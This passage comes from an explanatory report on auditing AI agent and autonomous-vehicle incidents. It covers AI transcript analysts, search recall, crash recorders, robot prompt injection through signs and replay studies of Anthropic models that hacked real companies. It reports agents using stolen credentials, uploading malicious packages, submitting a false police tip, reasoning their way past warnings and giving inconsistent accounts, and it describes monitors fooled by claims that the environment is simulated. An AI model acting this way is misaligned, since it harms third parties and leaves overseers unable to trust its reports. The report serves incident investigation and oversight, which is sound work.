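The model was better at naming the agent when it saw the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when it judged the log one step at a time. An auditor could use the first method to decide which transcripts deserve attention and the second to work through them.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses using *TRAIL*, a set of 148 agent records in which people had marked the errors. The best model they tested scored 11% overall. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. But the logs were far shorter than METR's, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that each failure has a single decisive error, which is a poor fit for an attack by 700 agents that copied one another.

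### Readers that accept the agent's story

An analyst can report every fact correctly and still give a misleading account. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analyst review the case, and it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board and, for all the agent knew, from the repository's owner as well.

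METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR worries that this made the examples in its report too charitable. It also suspects that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were.

Anthropic measured a similar effect in one of its monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the event. It ran the monitor on the run in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

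Monitors should sometimes see the reasoning. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into a company's system and later recognised that the company was real. The monitor flagged that transcript because the model had noticed and described the harm. The actions and results alone did not trigger a flag, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary exercise. An auditor could get two readings of a transcript, one with the reasoning and one without, and have a person review it wherever they disagree.

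Another problem with using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst was that about 5% of the attackers were instances of the same model. METR could not rule out that the model had slanted its analysis to protect other agents, and was not confident in its own ability to notice this. The model could also be biased unintentionally. If its training leads it to accept an excuse for its own actions, it may accept the same excuse when it analyzes another agent's.

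Auditors can reduce this risk by giving some transcripts to a model from a different developer. They can also read a random selection themselves, because the passages an AI analyst recommends won't include anything it is hiding or has overlooked. METR's investigators did this with some passages.

### Anthropic's searches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to look for similar cases of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, the review had found three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so the incidents might never have been discovered without this search.

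To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff came across those runs while gathering transcripts for METR and found a fourth incident in them. It dated from January 2026, whereas the July report had put the earliest incidents in April. Better judgement about what counts as an attack would not have helped, because the search had not covered those runs.

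Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The company reported on 9 September that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

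A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, covering four kinds of behaviour that the company rates as much less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

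According to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile commentary on the report, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model used a tip form for unsolved murders to send the Philadelphia police an invented sighting of a suspect, which the department's spam filter caught. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, nearly three weeks after publishing the results of its largest search.

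The October cases are consistent with the September claim, which covered only incidents at least as serious as the first four. They do show how much a search's findings depend on its purpose. Even someone who had looked at the Philadelphia run could easily have passed over it, because the model was supposed to be using real websites, so signs of internet access were normal, and it had not hacked anything. Freedom Bunker reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and doing anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms.

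A search can lose a case when someone gathers the transcripts, when the first filter discards most of them, or when the reader judges the rest. The losses multiply. If the collection includes 90% of the relevant runs, the filter keeps 90% of those and the reader recognises 80% of what it sees, the search as a whole finds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. This is its recall, the share of real cases that it finds. (The percentages are invented.)

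Finding the four known incidents again gives some evidence about the recall of Anthropic's search. If its recall were 47%, it would find all four about 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the recall is at least that high. But this assumes the four were a random sample of serious incidents, when all of them came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the wider search. The search may be worse at finding incidents that look different.

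### How much a search that finds nothing rules out

Suppose that auditors draw *n* transcripts at random, search them for some kind of misconduct and find none. They want an upper limit on *p*, the share of all transcripts that contain it. If the search has recall *r*, the chance that any one transcript produces a find is *p* × *r*, and the chance that *n* independent transcripts produce none is

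(1 − *pr*)^*n*

At 95% confidence, the auditors can reject any value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore where (1 − *pr*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *pr*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *pr* is small, ln(1 − *pr*) is close to −*pr*, so *npr* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*)

For a random sample of 1,300 transcripts with no finds, the limit depends heavily on recall.

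| Recall of the search | Highest share of transcripts that could contain the misconduct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.23%, or about 1 in 430 |
| 50% | 0.46%, or about 1 in 220 |
| 10% | 2.3%, or about 1 in 43 |
| 0% | No limit |

The calculation changes if the auditors search every transcript instead of a sample. If a search with recall *r* misses each case independently, the chance that it misses all *M* cases is (1 − *r*)^*M*. With recall of 50%, auditors who find nothing cannot rule out four cases, because they would miss all four about 6% of the time. With recall of 10%, they cannot rule out 28. A larger archive lowers the possible rate of misconduct, but the number of cases the search may have missed is the same for a thousand transcripts as for 481 million.

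Reading a sample of the transcripts that a search discarded does little to show whether the search missed rare incidents. Anthropic's first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts. If auditors read 3,000 of those at random, without overlooking anything, and found no incident, the upper limit on the incident rate would be 0.1%, which still allows for 472,000 transcripts with incidents.

Planting known cases is more informative. Auditors can insert transcripts that contain the misconduct, run the search without telling whoever operates it which ones they are, and count how many it finds. If the search finds all of 20 planted cases, its recall is at least 86% with 95% confidence. Finding all of 59 would raise that minimum recall to 95%. The result holds only for misconduct that resembles the planted cases, so a search that catches every crude falsification, like the one that printed SPOOFTEST,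 may still miss subtle ones.

Some kinds of misconduct can't be found by reading a transcript, however carefully. If an agent had erased part of its own transcript, along with the evidence of the attempt, no search of that transcript could have found either. A separate record can still reveal the gap, as it did when METR compared transcripts with the message board. Two of the 100 messages METR sampled came from parts of a transcript that had disappeared in a reset, and METR could tell only because the messages were still on the board. The comparison could not show whether the reset was an accident.

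## Sensor recordings from vehicles and robots

An AI agent doing office work reads text and acts by writing text, so a complete transcript holds nearly everything that reached it and everything it did. A car or robot takes in camera images, sound, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light) and acts by moving, so it produces no such record unless somebody builds a recorder into it.

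### What a recorder has to keep

Investigators who want to reconstruct a decision need five kinds of data:

- the raw sensor data
- what the software took the data to show, including the objects it detected, the label it gave each one and the path it expected each to take
- the action it chose, and the movement that followed
- any commands or advice from people, including people elsewhere
- the version of the software, with its settings

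A vehicle's recordings help investigators locate a failure. If a child appears in the camera images but not in the software's list of objects, the fault is in perception. If the list includes the child and the software chose to drive on, the fault is in planning. If the software ordered the brakes on and the car didn't slow down, the fault is probably mechanical.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why the record of human advice matters. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove past it while its stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car had sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and that the assistant answered "No". Without a record of that exchange,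 video of the street would suggest that the software had misread the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and an audit would have to establish why the car acted on a wrong answer that its own cameras could have contradicted.

Investigators need to know the software version because Waymo had already tried to fix the problem, and without the version number they can't tell whether an incident came from the original fault or a failed fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully deployed. The Austin incident also happened after that date, and a software update may do little when a person gives the wrong answer.

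### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence, which investigators reconstructed from the car's data.

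| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane | None |
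| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Start of a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel |

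The software predicted an object's path from its label, which suggested a likely goal, and from its earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually treated a newly labelled object as stationary. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a moment longer, the software assumed that the object was travelling along its lane. Neither prediction had the woman crossing the road. The software could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one.

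When the software determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to steer around her. Stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also designed the software to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the safety driver during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

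The car slowed by more than 1 mph between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact because of a planned right turn at the next junction. Someone who looked only at the speed column could mistake this for a late reaction to the woman.

### What the recording settled

The recording showed that the car had detected the pedestrian. The system had tracked her for 5.6 seconds and reported no sensor fault. Investigators could also check the car's speed and movement against data from Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, which had recorded them separately from Uber's equipment. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the planned slowdown had begun before the safety driver took the wheel.

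A camera facing into the car showed that the safety driver had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and kept her eyes there for about five seconds. Her phone was out of view, so the camera could not show what she was looking at. She told investigators she had been attending to a tablet that displayed the route and let her note unusual events. The tablet's log contained no interaction at that time, and records from streaming companies showed that her account had played a television programme throughout the trip.

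The forward-facing video could also mislead viewers into thinking that no driver could have avoided the woman, because she becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much easier to see there than in the video. A police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet away, almost ten seconds' travel at 45 mph. The officer knew what to look for and was driving at 5 mph, so that distance is an upper limit on how far away an ordinary driver would have noticed her. Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

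Investigators learned of other causes, which the recording did not show, from interviews and company documents. Uber's software turned off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its safety drivers. The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

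### Watching, replaying and simulating

Uber supplied the NTSB with a playback of the sensor data. A frame in KQED's *Safety Agency* shows the mapped lanes as orange lines, the car's path in purple and the distance ahead in yellow bands. Investigators can use such a playback to see what the software computed on the night of the crash, but they can't use it to test an explanation, because the driving software isn't running during playback.

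A replay runs the system's software again on the recorded data, so investigators can check whether it makes the same decisions and then change one thing to see its effect. In the Tempe case, they could make the software keep the woman's earlier positions when her label changed and see how soon it predicted the crossing. The data have to arrive in the original order. Uber's software, for example, gave more weight to the most recent detection, so radar data that arrived slightly late might change the label.

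Replaying recorded sensor data through the software is reliable only until the software acts differently from how it did in the incident. If it now brakes, for example, the later images show the view from places the car would no longer have reached, and the recorded pedestrian does not react to the braking. To find out what would have happened next, investigators need a counterfactual simulation, which calculates new views of the scene and models how other people would have reacted.

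That model matters more in some cases than in others. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and found that the software would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The car was then at least 74 metres away and could have stopped within about 30 metres, so her reaction would hardly have mattered. It is doubtful whether the new software would have recognised her so early in a real drive, because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

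Volvo's simulation depends much more on what the woman would have done. It tested whether the emergency braking that Uber had switched off would have prevented the crash, using 20 variations of her walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. But Volvo assumed that she would keep walking in a straight line at a steady speed, and that the sensors would work perfectly. The video shows her looking towards the car about a second before impact. If she had seen it brake and stopped in front of it, some of the 17 misses could have been collisions.

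Small assumptions about the car matter too. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The table shows how fast the car would have been going at the point of impact if it had started braking then.

| Assumption about the braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
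| Uber's limits at the time, which allowed braking to build up only gradually | About 35 mph |
| The faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash | About 23 mph |
| The most the road surface allowed, after a delay of 0.2 seconds | About 14 mph |
| The most the road surface allowed, with no delay | Stops just short |

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a more recent crash, in which a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run out between stopped cars and reported minor injuries. Investigators used video from the car and from a school's surveillance camera, and they have not yet determined the cause. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 to 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to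 a peer-reviewed model (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*).

The first figure is a measurement that investigators can check against the recording. The second also depends on assumptions about how fast the imagined human driver is going, when they notice the child, and how quickly they brake. A model that starts the imagined driver at 17 mph leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would have passed a queue of cars outside a school more slowly.

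### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. They argued that investigators would need one to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and so who was responsible. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

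Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft has fields for camera images, sound, touch and other sensors, and for a decision and the reason for it. It also records the position the software ordered for each motor separately from the position the motor reached. If a robot's arm hits someone, investigators can then tell whether the software ordered the movement or the motor overshot.

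Most of this is optional, however. A record of the robot's operation needs little more than the time and a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage to the data, so a manufacturer could comply without storing any images or decisions. Even the robot's version number is optional. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who altered a record could recalculate the checksum to match. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so staff who leave a robot running after an accident may lose the data they need.

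Winfield and colleagues hope the recorder will also let a robot answer the question "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that this conflicts with their own design, because the robot would have to read from a recorder that is supposed only to receive data.

### Rules for vehicles

Many cars carry an event data recorder, but regulators designed it for cars with human drivers. It stores measurements such as speed just before and during a crash. The European rules on EUR-Lex exclude sound and video. The parallel UN rule also leaves out location, date and time, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Such a recorder would have captured the Volvo's speed in Tempe, but not the changing labels its software gave the pedestrian.

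*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require a separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of UN guidance, the recorder should log when the automated system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer state. It should also store the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group agreed during drafting to require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

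That window would have covered everything in the Tempe table but missed the safety driver's habit of looking down, which investigators found only because Uber had kept video of the entire trip. The Austin car is a harder case because it touched nothing and might not have triggered a recording at all. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, describes the difficulty as defining a set of data that explains near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions.

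Longer recordings cost more to store. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European suppliers' association, warns that excessive requirements would inflate storage costs and complicate vehicle design. The association has an interest here because its members would bear some of those costs, but the objection is fair for raw lidar and video from every minute of every journey. A company could keep the raw data briefly and keep the much smaller log of labels, decisions and remote advice for months.

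### Signs, sounds and remote operators

A written sign can also deliver a prompt injection to a machine through its camera. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on such machines, notes that the camera can work perfectly in these cases. The fault is that the robot treats text in its surroundings as instructions to follow.

*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) tested instructions placed on surfaces such as walls, without access to the robot's software or the channel its user gives it tasks through. It reports that purely visual instructions could reliably get past the safety mechanisms of the systems it tested. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) compared altered task instructions with text in the environment, using a system in which language models direct several robots. Because that system could not read signs, the researchers added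 the text directly to its list of observations. The experiment therefore shows how the language models respond to a sign's text, but not whether a camera would have read the sign at an angle or in poor light.

An auditor has to determine whether words that a robot saw or heard changed its behavior. Suppose a warehouse robot carries a crate into a closed aisle, and the video shows a handwritten notice on the wall. The investigators replay the original images many times, then repeat the test with the notice painted out, and again with a harmless notice of the same size. If the robot enters the aisle only in the first version, the words on the notice caused it to enter. The investigators need the original images because replaying only the list of observations would skip the step in which the robot read the notice. They can test a spoken command the same way, by removing the speech from the recording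 and leaving the background noise.

Some traps for robots depend on where objects are placed and contain no text. *EnvTrap* (2026) rearranged the objects around robots so that an ordinarily safe action became dangerous, and compared the results with matched scenes that lacked the trap. The systems often took the action anyway, both in simulation and on physical robots. Investigators would find nothing by searching such a recording for suspicious text, so they would have to move the objects in a simulated copy of the scene and see whether the robot changed its plan. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether somebody had placed the objects deliberately or by accident.

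Investigators can check for a hidden human operator by comparing the decisions in the robot's log with the orders that reached its motors. An order that no decision accounts for must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a person with a remote control or a fault in the wiring. This check would find nothing in the Austin case, because the assistant never steered the car, which made its own decision after receiving a false answer. A useful log therefore also has to include the question, the answer, who gave it and the images that person saw, since "No" might be an honest reading of a blurred picture.

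### What a replay can miss

The recorded input may differ from the input the machine used. For example, a robot's camera might capture a notice in letters 12 pixels high, while the recorder saves a copy at a quarter of the width and height. The letters in the copy are three pixels high and unreadable. When investigators replay the recording, the robot does not respond to the notice, and they wrongly conclude that the notice played no part in the incident. Compression can also remove fine detail from full-size images. The draft standard for the ethical black box stores camera images as JPEG files, which normally lose some detail.

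The recording may also lack the input that led to the incident. The recorder may have overwritten it, or the robot may have read an instruction a week earlier and kept it in its memory or files. A replay of the last few minutes would then start from the wrong state unless investigators also restored that stored data.

The effect of false images on a replay depends on where they entered the system. If they entered before the recorder, the recording contains them and the replay reproduces the robot's behaviour perfectly, so investigators may believe in a sign that never existed. If they entered between the recorder and the driving software, the recording shows the real scene, and the replay produces a different decision from the one in the log. That mismatch may indicate tampering, although a wrong software version could also cause it.

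An independent record can expose false images introduced before the data reached the recorder, as it can false log entries. In Santa Monica, investigators had footage from the school's surveillance camera, and in Austin, the bus had its own cameras.

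## Re-running the system from the point of the incident

Investigators can restore the inputs of a text-based agent more exactly than those of a car, but the model may still act differently when it is run again. They need to know how much its behavior varies across runs with the same inputs before they can interpret the effect of changing something.

### Why identical input gives different output

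A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical input should produce identical output.

Re-running a model on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original output, even at temperature 0. In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight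 as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is more probable.

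Thinking Machines found that answers varied mainly because a server processes requests from many users in batches. The software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This was a bigger cause than the one engineers often blame, which is parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the server slower. A test that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some tuning.

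This fix can make new runs agree with one another, but they may still not match the original run, which depended on batch sizes that probably nobody recorded. Different hardware or software versions can also change the rounding. For an agent, small differences quickly become large ones, because a different command returns a different result and the agent plans its next step from that result.

The agent's surroundings change as well. In one of the Anthropic incidents described below, a public software registry removed the agent's malicious package within an hour. In another, the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. If investigators reconnected these agents to the internet, the agents would encounter different conditions and might attack the same companies again.

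### What to preserve

For a fair re-run, the operator has to keep at least:

- the exact version of the model, which may be an unreleased checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training)
- the settings, including the temperature and any safety filters
- the full context, meaning everything the model had in front of it at the chosen moment
- the environment, including files, tools, the results they returned and the system clock

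A complete log doesn't always show what was in the model's context when it acted. During a long run, the scaffolding may replace older text with a summary to save space, a step called compaction. Anthropic compacted the context twice during the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package. After the second compaction, the model became much more likely to acknowledge, when asked, that it might be affecting real systems. Investigators who fed it the whole log would be giving it different information from what it had when it acted.

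Anthropic reported that, in the same run, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on its clock as proof that somebody had staged its surroundings. Setting the clock to an earlier year would remove one of its reasons for believing this. Anthropic had also switched off its filters for these tests. It tried three runs, and the filters on its released models would have stopped all of them within the first 7,000 tokens, long before the agents reached the point that investigators wanted to study.

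### Resampling step by step

Suppose that an agent looking after a company's servers has deleted the only good backup of a database. Shortly before, it opened a note in which an employee called the backup "old". The investigators want to know whether that word contributed. (The case and its figures are invented.)

1. They choose a point in the transcript just after the agent read the note and before it wrote anything about it.
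2. They generate 100 continuations from the unchanged transcript, using simulated tools so that nothing real gets deleted. The agent deletes the backup in 46 of them.
3. They remove the word "old", leave everything else as it was, and generate another 100. The agent deletes the backup in 28.
4. They compare the two rates and work out how much of the difference could be chance.

The difference is 0.46 − 0.28 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Its standard error is

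√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 100) ≈ 0.067

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 13 points, either way, so it runs from 5 to 31 points. The word's presence very probably made deletion more likely, but the agent also deleted the backup in 28 runs without it, so the word can't be the whole explanation. With only 25 runs per condition, the margin would double to about 26 points, and the investigators could not rule out chance.

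They should also make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the employee's name. If the deletion rate falls just as much, the agent may be reacting to something else about the edited text.

The result also depends on where the re-run starts. Once the agent has written "I'll remove the old backup", it will probably delete it whatever the note says. Investigators who start there could wrongly conclude that the word had no effect.

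The interval applies only to what this agent does from this point on. All 200 runs share the same earlier history, so they give little information about how often such agents delete backups in general.

Comparing how often a system does something under two conditions takes far more runs when the act is rare. About 110 runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 46% and 28%. Detecting a difference between 2% and 1% with the same reliability takes about 2,300 runs per condition.

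### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of resampling after real incidents. Its models had broken into real companies' systems during exercises in which, as in ExploitGym, they had to capture a flag. The target in these exercises was fictional, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

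In its July report, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on operational failure because it thought the instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It was also somewhat encouraged by the differences between the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

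The July report itself contained reasons to doubt the explanation. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had certified the websites it visited. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that claims about a model's beliefs need more care when the model uses motivated reasoning.

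By the end of August, Anthropic was using the same term. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes its statement that the incidents reflected "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The full assessment in September called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness and withdrew the strong claims about what Claude had believed.

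### Testing what Mythos 5 said it believed

The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. In the fictional company's files, the model found a document saying that an employee regularly installed a certain Python package, which did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the employee's computer to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. To get one, it tried to obtain a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for it, and eventually found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

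Anthropic first checked whether the model could have recognised the evidence that the system was real. It showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results were probably real. In the original run, the model had clearly described only 1% as real, had attributed 72% to the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the rest. This difference is good evidence that the preceding context affected the model's judgement, although a direct question may also lead a model to notice things it would otherwise overlook.

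Anthropic then resampled from two points: action 58, before the model had done any harm, and action 67, just before it committed to the plan. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, or signs that it was fake. At action 67, adding signs that it was real increased how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. But with either kind of sign, the model kept acting outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations. In one, it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

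The result casts doubt on July's explanation. If the model's stated belief permitted the attacks, evidence that weakened the belief should have reduced them. A possible defence is that the model still thought it was more likely to be in a simulation. That would make its belief more sincere, but its conduct would be just as reckless, given what it was about to publish.

When Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating the truth, that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

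Another experiment tested whether the model carried on mainly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
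| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. The effect complicates all resampling from the middle of a transcript, since the model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour.

### Asking the model mid-run

Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points and inserted a question about whether Mythos 5's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400. After the second compaction, the rate jumped to about 40%.

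The early figure weakens the claim that the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It suggests that the model could recognise the danger when it made the decision and became less likely to say so as the run went on.

When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also asked the model why it was continuing if it thought harm was possible. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew its admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

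These contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a fixed belief. Some could be deliberate falsehoods, or the model may have had no fixed belief and worked out a new answer to each question. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### The research model and Opus 4.7

The research model had looked better in July because it had stopped by itself. Anthropic resampled from the moment when the model recognised a real company's name and let each continuation run for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the continuations, so the good outcome in the original run was probably luck.

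The model's chance of stopping over a longer run depends on how much its earlier decisions influence later ones. If every block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. If the model tends to repeat its earlier decisions, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

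| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| | Company's details made to look fake | Backed off in 0% |
| | Neutral sentence placed in its reasoning | Backed off in 14% |
| | Sentence saying the environment was simulated | Backed off in 0% |
| | Sentence saying the environment was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real target in 69% |
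| | Record showing a business registered years earlier | Acted in 67% |
| | Banner on the website forbidding access | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |
| | Operator's note forbidding access | Acted in 0% |

The model backed off more often even with the neutral sentence inserted, perhaps because any inserted sentence interrupts it. The fairer baseline for the other inserted sentences is therefore 14%, and their effect is still very large by that comparison.

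The research model had spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether its internet was real before deciding it was in a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so the mistake was not a chance result. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. Unlike Mythos 5, this model at least partly admitted its bias every time Anthropic asked about it.

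The model also seems to have lacked a way to end the task without penalty. Anthropic edited the instructions to allow this if the environment had failed, and continued the run from the point where the model discovered that its original target was gone. The model gave up within four turns in every continuation. An operator could act on that finding without determining what the model believed.

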